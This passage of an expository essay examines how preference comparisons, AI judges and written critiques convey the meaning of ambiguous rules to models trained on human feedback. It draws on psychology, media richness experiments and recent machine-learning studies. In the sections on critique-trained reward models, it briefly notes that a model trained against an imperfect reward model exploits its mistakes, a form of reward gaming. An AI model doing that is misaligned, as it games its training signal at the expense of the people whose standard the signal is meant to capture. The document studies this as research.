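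A majority vote is therefore a reasonable way to settle a rule if the voters are a suitable group, know that they are deciding the rule, and vote on stated interpretations of it, perhaps after discussing them. Standard preference training meets none of these conditions. As the Borda example shows, it does not even guarantee that the majority's preferred answer wins.

### Preferences that form during the question

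Counting votes makes most sense if people have a view before they vote. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that they often do not. As Ghafouri and colleagues describe his work, people build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. One sign of this is that people may choose one option but rate another higher. They also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, which are the same fact.

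Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 14 cases as constructed preferences and 25 as ratings with no real preference behind them. One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not show how common constructed preferences are among ratings in general.

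In one case that closely resembles the balance rule, a person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem either suitably balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came to mind. If so, this person had no settled reading of "balanced" for the ratings to reveal.

The same could happen to a rule's author. Someone who has never considered the shape of the Earth might compare several answers about taxes, come to think of balance as equal space, and then apply that idea to the flat-Earth prompt. If they had started with the flat-Earth prompt, they might have chosen reading B. This is not necessarily a bad way to decide, since people often work out what they think by considering examples. But the author should see cases of both kinds, in more than one order, and confirm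 the resulting reading in words. A paid rater who forms a view in the same way has no authority to settle the rule, and the developer may never learn that the rater formed the view while rating.

### Model judges that do not say "it depends"

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models may conceal indecision even more than people do. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions that the lists of preferences they were given did not always settle. For example, if somebody ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst, the ranking does not show whether they would rather have a and d together or b and c. On almost every question like this, all four models chose the set with the best single item, even when it was the only item in its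 set and the other set had 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped with some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it for questions that had an answer. On incomplete rankings, GPT-5.2 made the same kind of mistake unprompted. The models were reasoning about stated preferences rather than judging outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about model judges.

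Studies of judging suggest that whether a judge reports a tie or abstains depends a lot on how developers ask. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that compared answers directly declared a tie on 3.9% of pairs, while scoring the same answers separately produced ties on 59.8%. The five models in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) never abstained when the prompt required a choice, but abstained on 82% to 94% of items under one prompt that allowed it. Indecision can also appear as inconsistency, which a developer who asks only once would miss because each verdict looks firm. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges assessing search results changed between 24% and 45% of their verdicts when the two texts swapped places.

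Value judgments seem to be harder for models to leave open. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When a coin flip was an option, the models rarely chose it, while people chose it much more often. Without that option, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' choices. Training smaller models on human decisions made them express indecision more often, but mostly in the wrong cases, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people were undecided. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may behave differently.

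A judge model that applies one reading without saying so would hide the disagreement in the flat-Earth example. If it chose the round-Earth answer 99% of the time, the reward model would learn a difference of about 4.6, compared with 0.41 from the divided human raters. That would look like near-unanimous support for reading B, although it would only reflect how one model interprets the rule. A developer could guard against this by having the judge apply each reading in turn and allowing it to answer "it depends on what 'balanced' means."

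## Do people resolve ambiguity better through richer media?

Media richness theory, which management researchers developed in the 1980s, predicts that people resolve ambiguity better through richer media. According to the theory, yes-or-no answers and numbers are poor ways to settle what something means, so it seems to support the argument against comparisons. Experiments have mostly not found the predicted benefit. However, they tested only media that let people hold a conversation, which raters cannot do by clicking on the better of two answers.

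### What the theory predicts

Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, argue that organisations process information for two reasons, to reduce uncertainty and to reduce equivocality. Uncertainty is a lack of answers to questions people already know how to ask. If clerical staff keep resigning, for example, managers can survey them about their reasons. Equivocality is conflict between interpretations. Their example is deciding whether to buy another company. No data can show for sure whether the two companies would fit together, so the managers have to talk until they agree on what the problem is and whether the purchase would solve it.

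Daft and Lengel illustrate uncertainty with the game of twenty questions, in which each yes-or-no answer makes the player more likely to identify the hidden object. They argue that nobody can play this game when equivocality is high, because people don't know which questions to ask and would not get clear answers if they did. An experimenter could reproduce equivocality in a laboratory by giving the players contradictory instructions or leaving them to make up their own game.

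They also describe uncertainty as not knowing the value of a variable, and equivocality as not knowing whether the variable exists. A learner faces uncertainty when it has to find out how much extra space the balance rule gives to the better-supported side. It faces equivocality when it has never considered whether an answer may declare a winner, which reading C forbids.

Richness, in their definition, is the ability of information "to change understanding within a time interval". Four features make a medium rich:

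- fast replies, which let people check and correct an interpretation
- many cues, such as tone of voice and facial expression
- ordinary language, which can express more than numbers
- a personal focus, as in a message written for one particular reader

On this basis, Daft and Lengel rank face-to-face conversation as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents and, last, numerical reports. They predict that organisations will do better if they use rich media for equivocal matters and lean media for clear ones. They also place written rules at the lean end, because they expect people to settle what a rule means before writing it down. AI companies often write rules before settling what they mean. The panel of models that He and colleagues assembled disagreed about many of Anthropic's published rules, so the meaning of those rules was evidently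 still open.

In an earlier report, *Information Richness*, Daft and Lengel (1983) tell a story that resembles feedback in AI training. The dean of a business school wanted to give extra pay rises to the ten best-performing professors. Department heads nominated 17, but it wasn't clear how to compare an article on finance with one on marketing, or how much teaching should count. The dean had the heads rate all 17 on a ten-point scale and rewarded those with the highest averages. Several professors complained that the best work had gone unrewarded. The following year the dean and the heads spent a day debating the professors' records, and the faculty accepted the outcome.

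These were scalar ratings of an ambiguous criterion, and their average could not show whether the heads had applied it differently. But the story is only an illustration. The heads may have learnt from the first year's complaints, and people may accept a decision after a long debate even if it is no better. The discussion may also have helped only because it settled how much teaching and publications should count, in which case the heads could have gone back to ratings afterwards.

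### Evidence from managers' choices

Early support for the theory came largely from studies of which medium managers choose. In *Message equivocality, media selection, and manager performance* (1987), Daft, Lengel and Trevino reported that high-performing managers were more sensitive than low-performing ones to the relationship between a message's ambiguity and a medium's richness. This is only a correlation, so good managers may succeed partly because they pick the right medium, or they may just be better at sensing which medium their colleagues consider appropriate.

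Dennis and Valacich point out in *Rethinking Media Richness* that researchers typically gave managers hypothetical messages and asked how they would send each one. The answers show which media managers think work, but media richness theory is about which media actually work. Testing it requires giving people an ambiguous task, assigning them a medium and measuring how well they do.

### A test with pairs of students

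Kinney and Watson (1992) ran such a test in *The Effect of Medium and Task on Dyadic Communication*, with 234 students working in pairs. They randomly assigned each pair to talk face to face, talk by telephone, or type messages that appeared immediately on both partners' screens. Every pair did two tasks. In one, the partners agreed on answers to eight math and verbal problems from a graduate admissions exam. In the other, a task with no correct answer, they divided a charity's money among six competing projects. The students rated the charity task as about twice as equivocal as the exam problems.

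Kinney and Watson measured agreement because nobody could grade the quality of a charity decision. Each student answered alone before the conversation and again after it, and the researchers calculated how much closer the partners' answers had become. They also asked how satisfied the students were with the communication.

| | Face to face | Telephone | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, test problems | 10.5 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
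| Minutes, charity task | 7.0 | 7.6 | 21.9 |
| Gain in agreement, test problems | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain in agreement, charity task | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Satisfaction out of 7, test problems | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Satisfaction out of 7, charity task | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The medium made no significant difference to agreement or satisfaction. Kinney and Watson also did not find the pattern the theory requires, in which richer media help on the charity task and hinder on the test problems. On both tasks, pairs who typed took about three times as long as pairs who met in person, although the theory implies that text should have been quicker for the test problems.

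The result for agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On the charity task, the gain was slightly larger face to face (0.5) than by text (0.4), as the theory predicts. With about 39 pairs in each medium and a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±0.13. The data are therefore consistent with no true benefit from meeting face to face, but also with a benefit of about 0.2, half of what the typing pairs gained.

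Another defence of the theory is that it defines richness by the understanding gained within a given time, and Kinney and Watson set no time limit. If the typing pairs needed three times as long to reach similar agreement, then text was by definition the leaner medium, and a deadline might have exposed the difference. This defence is somewhat persuasive, especially for paid raters, who are often in a hurry. But it does not support the idea that richness matters more when a task is equivocal, because text was also much slower for the test problems. The simplest explanation is that people type more slowly than they talk.

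The experiment is hard to interpret for two reasons. The students found the test problems both clearer and harder, so difficulty might explain any difference between the tasks. They also had no choice of medium, and Kinney and Watson suggest that people stuck with a lean medium may overcome its limits by trying harder. An employee who can ignore an unclear email might not make that effort.

### Later experiments

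In *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, Dennis and Kinney (1998) had pairs make decisions through video or computer messages. They varied two of the four features of richness, how many cues the medium carried and how quickly partners could respond. Participants noticed both differences, but matching richer media to the more equivocal task did not improve decision quality, decision time, the gain in agreement or satisfaction. Pairs with fewer cues took longer, especially on the less equivocal task, where the theory predicts that lean media do best.

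Both experiments were new tests of the same prediction rather than strict replications, because the theory's early support came from managers' choices and there was no original finding about performance to repeat. Dennis and Kinney kept several measures from the 1992 study but used different media. The prediction failed in two different set-ups, which counts against the theory. But the two tests share an author, and both put people in pairs, where it is easy to ask a partner what they mean.

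The evidence is more favourable for negotiation. Mennecke, Valacich and Wheeler (2000), in *The Effects of Media and Task on User Performance*, tested an extension of the theory that predicts how well each medium suits each type of task. Pairs worked face to face or by videophone, telephone or typed messages. In one task, the partners had to pool facts that only one of them held. In the other, they had to reach an agreement despite preferences based on their personal values. The results largely fitted the predictions for negotiation, but not for pooling facts.

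The two tasks resemble two of the situations behind an ambiguous rule. When an author knows what the balance rule means and a rater does not, one person has information that the other lacks, much as in the fact-pooling task. When members of a committee want different things from the rule, they have to negotiate. If the results carry over, a typed explanation may serve a rater about as well as a meeting, while the committee might do better to meet. But this is a lot to infer from one experiment, and the charity task, which also depended on people's values, showed no clear benefit from meeting in person, perhaps because strangers with no stake in the money gave way easily.

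Baker (2002), in *The Effects Of Synchronous Collaborative Technologies On Decision Making*, found another exception. Among 64 teams whose members were in different places, those with only text and those with only audio made decisions of similar quality, but adding video to audio led to significantly better strategic decisions. So visual cues may sometimes help, although Baker compared media on one sort of decision and didn't test whether such cues matter more when a task is equivocal.

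Reviews of many experiments have reached mixed results on computer communication in general. Fjermestad's *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (2004) covered experiments on software that helps groups discuss and make decisions. The most common result was no difference from meeting in person, and 29.2% of results favoured the software. Baltes, Dickson and colleagues (2002), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making*, found that groups that communicated by computer were, on average, less effective, slower and less satisfied than groups that met in person.

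The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Fjermestad counted results, and a small experiment will often report no difference even where a modest one exists. Baltes and colleagues combined effect sizes, which can reveal a disadvantage that single experiments miss. The software in Fjermestad's review also often did more than carry messages, such as collecting ideas or organising votes, which could make up for missing cues. Even a general disadvantage for computers would not confirm media richness theory, which predicts that the disadvantage depends on how equivocal the task is.

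### Conveying and converging

Dennis and Valacich counted five experiments on performance that together contradicted media richness theory, including the two that Kinney co-authored. In response, they proposed media synchronicity theory in 1999. They argue that media have no fixed order from rich to lean, because which medium is richest depends on what people need at that moment. Face-to-face conversation allows fast replies, but people can't edit a remark before making it or reread it later. Email is slow but allows both.

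They list five capabilities of a medium: how fast people can reply, how many kinds of symbols it carries, how many conversations can run at once, whether people can revise a message before sending it, and whether they can reread it later. They stop classifying whole tasks as equivocal or uncertain, and instead treat almost every shared task as involving two processes that benefit from different media.

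Conveyance is the exchange of information, followed by time to think about it. It benefits from media that let many people contribute at once and reread what others wrote. Fast replies can harm conveyance, because people who feel they must answer immediately tend to fall back on habits and stereotypes. Convergence is agreeing on what the information means and confirming that everyone has agreed. It benefits from fast replies and a single conversation that everybody follows. *Virtual teams in and out of synchronicity* (DeLuca and Valacich, 2006) applies the theory to specific media: email or a bulletin board may suit conveyance, and a meeting or telephone call may be better for convergence.

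A committee deciding what the balance rule means could therefore use both writing and meetings. Members might first circulate difficult cases, such as the flat-Earth prompt, with their written views on what the rule requires in each. After a few days to think, they could meet to choose a reading. Writing first might keep them from settling on equal space just because somebody proposed it first, and meeting might reveal that two members mean different things by "contested".

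Dennis and Valacich expect many parallel conversations to hinder convergence because nobody can keep track of them all. They make an exception for groups that have a framework for combining people's views and a way to vote. Preference data seems to fit this exception only partly. The reward model combines the choices of many raters who work in parallel, but those choices are preferences between answers, not interpretations of a rule, and nobody confirms that the raters agree on an interpretation. A vote on explicitly stated interpretations would fit the exception much better.

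The theory also predicts that people who have worked together for a long time have less need for fast, synchronised communication, because their shared norms and experiences help them understand short messages. New groups and groups with new members need more of it. By this reasoning, a company that often replaces its raters should spend more time talking to them about its rules than one with a stable team.

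Media synchronicity theory explains why a single ranking of media might fail, but it has less evidence than its critique of the older theory. An early laboratory experiment, *Beyond Media Richness* (1998), compared how well different media served conveyance and convergence, and gave the theory preliminary support. The theory is also harder to refute, because if most tasks mix the two processes, a researcher who finds no difference between email and a meeting can always suppose that the advantages cancelled out. A fair test has to separate the processes, as the 1998 experiment tried to do. Much of the evidence on both theories also comes from a small group of researchers, since Dennis and Valacich each co-authored one of the experiments described above.

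*Channel Preference and Communication Effectiveness in Post-Pandemic Workspaces* (2025) reassessed the older theory now that many workplaces rely heavily on digital channels. But it examined which channels employees prefer, and preferences, like the managers' choices of the 1980s, don't show which channels resolve ambiguity better. People may well prefer a video call for an ambiguous matter and still resolve it just as well in writing.

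### Where a comparison falls on the scale

A preference comparison has none of the four features that make a medium rich. The table lists it alongside the three media in Kinney and Watson's experiment.

| | Ordinary language | Chance to reply or ask | Cues beyond words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Voice, face and gesture |
| Telephone | Yes | Yes | Voice |
| Typed conversation | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
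| Comparison | No | No | None |

The experiments compared the first three rows, which differ mainly in their cues. Dennis and Kinney also varied the speed of replies, but their participants could still reply. Moving from a typed conversation to a comparison removes language and the chance to ask questions, and none of the experiments removed either. So even if people do about as well with fewer cues, it doesn't follow that they can resolve ambiguity without language or questions.

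A typed conversation can carry far more information than a single preference comparison. Kinney and Watson's pairs typed for about 22 minutes on the charity task. At only ten words a minute between them, two partners would have exchanged 220 words. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so this is about 1,000 bits, compared with at most one bit for a comparison. Most of those words were probably unnecessary, and a developer can collect thousands of comparisons, so the amount of information may not be the main obstacle.

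Language also lets people raise a possibility that nobody had listed. A student dividing the charity's money could type, "Should we fund what people need most or what works best?" This adds a variable that the partner can accept or reject, or the partner can propose another. But a rater who thinks an answer about taxes should not have declared a winner can only choose the other answer. If that answer is also shorter, the learner may infer that the rater likes brevity.

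The null results weaken the argument that comparisons must fail as AI feedback because resolving ambiguity requires rich media and comparisons are the leanest medium. The claim that ambiguity requires rich media has little experimental support, at least as a general rule about cues and speed. A developer who relied on it might arrange in-person meetings with raters when a typed discussion would have worked equally well, though more slowly. An argument against comparisons has to rely on more specific problems with what they can identify, such as a missing reading or a rule about many answers at once.

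The null results don't support comparisons either. They suggest that people can do without a face or a voice when they still have words. The lean medium in these experiments was a form of dialogue, and it performed well. If anything, the results are encouraging for developers who want to add written feedback or questions to training, because those also work through text.

### When twenty questions are enough

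Daft and Lengel's claim about yes-or-no questions is more relevant to comparisons than their ranking of media is, but the experiments did not test it. The claim can be right even if, as calculated earlier, twenty error-free answers can pick out one reading from more than a million, because the claim and the calculation concern different situations.

Suppose the learner has readings A and B on its list and a rater holds one of them. These interpretations conflict, so the rule is equivocal by Daft and Lengel's definition. But the question to put to the rater is already clear, which is how they would judge the two answers to the flat-Earth prompt. The variable is known and only its value is missing, which is what Daft and Lengel call uncertainty. The two halves of their account therefore classify this case differently. In organisations, people with several interpretations often also don't know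 which questions to ask, but either can occur without the other.

The second half of the account is more useful for AI training. Resolving an ambiguous rule is like playing twenty questions if the learner has a list of possible readings and someone has one of them in mind. If the right reading is not on the list, the learner does not know which pair of answers to show, and Daft and Lengel's argument applies. It also applies when the rule's author is undecided, because twenty questions works only if the other player has already chosen an object.

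Daft and Lengel expect managers in that position to create an answer rather than discover one, by exchanging opinions until they agree on an interpretation. Comparisons could still supply examples for such a conversation, but a reward model that receives only the clicks would miss the agreed interpretation.

This also suggests an order of work. Daft and Lengel describe planning as beginning with meetings, in which managers agree on aims, and continuing with schedules and figures that compare performance with those aims. A developer could likewise begin with a discussion to settle which reading of the balance rule applies, then use comparisons to learn how much space a weak view deserves. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in 2022 when they used a chat room to answer raters' questions that the written instructions didn't answer.

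### Partners with a shared background

People who already understand each other can settle a lot in a few words. Kinney and Watson's students were strangers, but they came from the same undergraduate class and presumably had similar ideas about what a charity is for. A partner could write "the hospital is more urgent" without explaining what made a project urgent. The text condition's success depended on this shared understanding as well as on the medium.

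According to channel expansion theory, a related account from the 1990s, experience with a medium, a partner, a topic or an organisation can make a lean medium seem richer. *Channel Expansion Theory*, by Ou, Carlson and colleagues, combines 31 quantitative studies of this idea and describes earlier results as often mixed. The studies concern a medium's perceived richness rather than how well it works. Still, the idea is plausible and could apply to clicks. If a model's designers had discussed the balance rule with a rater for months, they might understand immediately why the rater rejected a half-and-half answer about the shape of the Earth.

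It is unclear how much background a reward model shares with its raters. Developers usually build reward models from language models, which have been trained on a huge amount of human writing about fairness, evidence and controversy. This training may make a reward model more likely to infer that a rater dislikes false balance than that the rater likes the word "round". That background gives it a large advantage over the learner in the backflip experiment, which started with no information about its goal. A language model could therefore infer more about what a rater wants than the rater's click alone conveys.

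But background knowledge helps only if it favors the intended reading. A reward model trained on many arguments against false balance may favor reading B before it sees any comparisons. If the company meant A, the same few comparisons will do less to move the model towards that reading. Two students can discover in a typed conversation that they have understood a word differently, because one of them will eventually write something that puzzles the other. The rater never sees how the reward model interpreted a choice, so they can't discover a misunderstanding this way.

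### Agreement and correct generalisation

The experiments on people also measured a different kind of success from the one a developer needs, which is a model that applies a rule correctly to prompts nobody discussed. In the charity task, Kinney and Watson recorded how far two partners' views of one division of money converged. If two raters discussed only the tax question and agreed on it, their conversation would count as a success by that kind of measure, even if one still held reading A and the other reading B.

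People can also agree without understanding each other, for example when one partner gives in to finish sooner. Kinney and Watson guarded against this by asking the students for private answers afterwards. On the charity task, these answers tended to stay closer to the students' original views than on the test problems. But the private answers covered the same six projects. Asking about new projects would have shown whether the partners had reached a shared principle or only compromised.

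The students' tasks also differed from what a model has to do. The charity task was equivocal because people value different things, and nobody had to work out what another person meant by an ambiguous instruction. Mennecke and colleagues' fact-pooling task did involve hidden information, but it was facts about a problem, not what someone meant. None of these tasks had an author who meant something definite, a learner who didn't know what that was, and new cases the learner could get wrong. The earlier work on context and deliberation that Dong and colleagues cite is closer to the choice a developer faces.

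A direct test would be fairly simple. The researcher would give one person in each pair a definite reading of the balance rule and show the other, the learner, only its wording. Some pairs could communicate only through comparisons, others through typed messages, and the rest by talking, all for the same amount of time. Each learner, working alone, would then judge new answers, including answers to prompts on which A and B conflict.

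The researcher should also vary what learners know at the start, giving some a list of readings that includes the right one and others a list that omits it. If Daft and Lengel are right about questions, learners limited to comparisons should do reasonably well with the complete list and badly with the incomplete one. Learners who can type should do well with both, and talking should add little if the null results hold. The same design would work with a language model as the learner, and would also show how far the model's background knowledge can make up for a missing reading.

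## Does written critique convey what comparisons cannot?

A written critique is feedback in ordinary language on what is right or wrong with an output. Unlike a comparison, it can describe an interpretation of a rule that the learner had never considered. In experiments, models also tend to learn more from critiques than from scores. However, nearly all of these experiments kept the standard of quality fixed, so they are better evidence that critiques speed up learning than that critiques resolve ambiguous rules.

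### What one sentence can add

A learner that considers only readings A (equal space) and B (space in proportion to the evidence) of the balance rule can misinterpret the clicks of a rater who holds reading C, which forbids taking sides. If the rater can write comments, they might respond to an answer that declares a winner with "Don't tell people which side is right." That comment supplies both the variable the learner lacked (whether an answer contains a verdict) and the value the rater wants (no verdict).

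A written critique conveys information partly through what the rater chose to mention. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) used this in a method for teaching robots. When a user says "move farther from the stove", the learner infers that a path farther from the stove would be better, and also that this change would help more than others the user could have requested, such as moving faster. Similarly, a rater who objects to the verdict rather than the length or tone probably considers the verdict the main problem.

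Yang and colleagues asked ten people to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon while keeping clear of a pan, both by choosing between movements and by typing comments. In surveys afterwards, the participants rated the comments 23.9% higher on average than the comparisons. A comment also took 11.3% less time than a comparison, perhaps because people had to watch only one movement. Still, more of them found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six). The robot could use only comments about things in its earlier training data. So a critique can add a missing interpretation only if the learner can represent what the critique describes. This is a smaller problem for a language model, whose training data surely covers the idea of taking sides.

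Critiques can be ambiguous too. Some, like "this isn't balanced," only repeat the rule. "Don't tell people which side is right" might mean that an answer should never contain a verdict, or only that it shouldn't contain one when the evidence is divided, as it is on taxes. A learner that adopts the broader meaning will stop saying that the Earth is round. "Too much about the flat Earth" fits reading B, but a rater could also write it because they hold reading A and think the question is not contested, or because they just want a shorter answer.

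Even a clear correction leaves open how far it applies. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for a short program that returns all numbers "from 1 to n". The model includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." This settles which of the request's two readings applies here, but not what the model should do the next time somebody writes "from 1 to n". Training on the correction would also affect answers to other users, some of whom do want n included.

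### Turning critiques into training

A chatbot can follow a critique within a conversation without any training. Making the lesson last is harder, so that the model gives a good first answer to people who have never criticised it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) orders the training methods by how much of the critique's wording they preserve.

In one early approach, the model revises an answer in response to a critique, and the developer trains it to give the revised answer straight away. According to Tayal and colleagues, early studies left the critique out of training. The model is then trained on a tax answer without a verdict and has to infer what made it better, much as it would from a comparison. Later studies included the critique so that models could learn which corrections follow from which comments. A model trained this way may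 learn to follow every critique, including mistaken ones.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to match its own feedback-guided answers. The model answers a prompt, receives a critique and answers again. Training then changes how likely the model is to give the second answer to the original prompt, without the critique. The weight on each second answer is

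weight = score of the second answer − average score of the first answers

Suppose a quarter of the first answers to a puzzle are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. Subtracting their average of 0.25 from the score of a correct second answer gives it a weight of 0.75, so the model learns to give it more often. An incorrect second answer gets −0.25, so the model learns to avoid it, which it could not learn by imitating successful revisions alone. Subtracting the average score of the second answers instead would have been a mistake, because a critique that always led to a correct revision would then produce weights of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from it.

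Hübotter and colleagues train the model without a second answer. They show it the feedback along with its original answer, and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) had it seen the feedback first. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06 gets a value of ln(0.06 / 0.6), about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. This method could single out the sentence that declares a winner, whereas a low score applies to the whole answer. On programming problems with error messages as feedback, a model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for one trained only on scores.

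Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique that each of its answers would receive, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This training lowers the loss −ln P(critique | prompt, answer). It does not directly teach the model to write better answers, but a model that can predict "you shouldn't have picked a side" has had to learn that verdicts matter to the critic. Predicting critiques is especially useful when success is rare, because a model that solves only one puzzle in a thousand can still receive a critique after each failure.

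The table shows how well a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did on its first answers after training, with no critique available. The critiques used in training came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | Scores only | Matching guided answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about who is lying | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Competition maths | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Short stories, out of 10 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

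The gains were large on the puzzles and small in maths. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, training the learner to match the guided answers worked clearly worse. So both the second attempt and the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content was probably advice on how to solve the puzzles, since the critic was much larger than the learner.

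### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Developers can also use critiques to train the reward model. Many recent reward models are language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Their training usually rewards them only for matching a human's choice, which a model can do half the time by guessing.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with ones written by people, and counted a model's critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. These figures may be somewhat too high, because two people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

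In one example, a person rejected one of two answers about the French Revolution for its historical inaccuracies. A reward model rejected the same answer, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the other was better structured. The mistaken reason does no harm on that pair, but on the next one the reward model may well prefer a false answer with better structure. Similarly, a reward model that picked the round-Earth answer because it was shorter would agree with raters who hold reading B only until a flat-Earth answer was the shorter one.

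Wang and colleagues therefore changed what the training rewards. A wrong choice earns 0. A right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the reward model's critique makes largely the same main points as the human's. A separate language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures the overlap. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for data without them.

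Across seven test sets, a reward model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% accuracy with the bonus and 61.6% without it, and accuracy was higher with the bonus on all seven. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which does not match its individual results.) The researchers then trained a chatbot with each reward model. Four AI judges preferred the chatbot from the critique-trained reward model in 52% of cases and the other in 39%, with the rest ties. The accuracy gain is modest, perhaps because good and bad reasons lead to the same choice on most test pairs. Critique training should matter more on pairs where they lead to different choices, but Wang and colleagues did not test those separately.

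### What a score leaves out

Turning a critique into a number before training discards most of what made it useful. Suppose the critique "Don't tell people which side is right" becomes a score of 4 out of 10. A dull answer or one with an invented statistic might also get a 4. The reward model has to infer from many such scores what the low-scoring answers have in common, and it may never separate the effect of giving a verdict from the effect of length.

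Most of the methods above use scores somewhere, which is not a problem in itself. Wang and colleagues' bonus is a number, but the reward model gets it only by writing down the right reasons, so it still learns from the content of the human's critique.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, includes an analysis that seems to favour comparisons. It uses HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied Wang and colleagues' human critiques. Several people judged each pair of answers in the dataset and explained their choices. One person's choice supplied most of the available information about which answer the majority preferred, and their explanation added little. This is not very surprising, since each person's choice is one of the votes that make up the majority. Explanations did add about 0.9 bits of information about how strongly a person preferred an answer. The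 survey concludes that comparisons are often enough to learn which answers people generally prefer, but that more specific goals need richer feedback.

Finding out what a rule means is one of those specific goals. Comments can distinguish readings A and B even on prompts where both lead to the same choice, such as the tax question. One rater might write that the even answer "gives both sides the same space", and another that it "reflects how divided the evidence is". If raters explain themselves this precisely, many more prompts would help reveal which reading a rater holds.

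### Expert feedback on stories and research plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert time critiques can save. In their setup, experts can judge a model's work well but have time to review only a small part of it, so a weaker reward model does most of the grading and the experts' critiques correct it from time to time. Strong language models stood in for the human experts.

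In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI alignment research proposals and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece it saw, then scored the piece out of 100.

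When a model trains against an imperfect reward model, the scores the expert gives its work usually rise at first and then fall, as the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ye and Benton therefore trained in rounds. After each round, they collected critiques of the model's latest work and used them to update the reward model.

They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

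Training directly on the expert's own scores gave the best results. It took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. The table gives the share of this gain that each method recovered. For example, a method that raised story scores by 31 points would recover about 80%. Where the researchers report it, the table also gives how many times fewer expert judgments the method needed than direct training.

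| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reward model alone | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques used to improve the writer's instructions | 0% | 25% |
| Critiques used to write a rubric for the reward model | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on critiques, less data | 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on critiques, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

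The rubrics needed the fewest judgments, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first round, and on the research plans they did no better than the weak reward model alone. Showing the reward model a few of the expert's critiques as examples also mostly failed, although it recovered about 35% of the gap on stories when each topic had its own examples. Having the expert critique the outputs that were hardest for the reward model, rather than random ones, made no clear difference.

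Fine-tuning worked much better, but it required thousands of critiques. Even the smallest version for the stories began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. A language model can write these in an afternoon, while a human expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 500 hours for the first 3,000.

On Ye and Benton's story task, critiques could replace the expert's scores, but not the reverse. When they trained a reward model on the scores alone, using as much data as in the largest fine-tuning run, the expert's scores began to fall within 200 training steps in every round. With the critique-trained reward model, they could train for 800 steps between updates. A reward model trained on the critiques alone recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on both.

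Some of that difference may arise because the critique-trained reward models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only model produced a number directly. Reasoning could make a reward model harder to exploit even if the critiques had taught it nothing new about the expert's standard. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

### Was anything ambiguous?

The savings do not show that critiques resolve ambiguity, because the expert's standard was fixed and the weak reward model had it from the start. Both graded from the same written prompt, which for stories called for logical coherence and marked down clichés and "explicit philosophical musings". The reward model's scores already tended to rise and fall with the expert's, but it was probably worse at spotting clichés and judging how many points to deduct for them. Those gaps are residual uncertainty,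 and the critiques may simply have reduced it faster.

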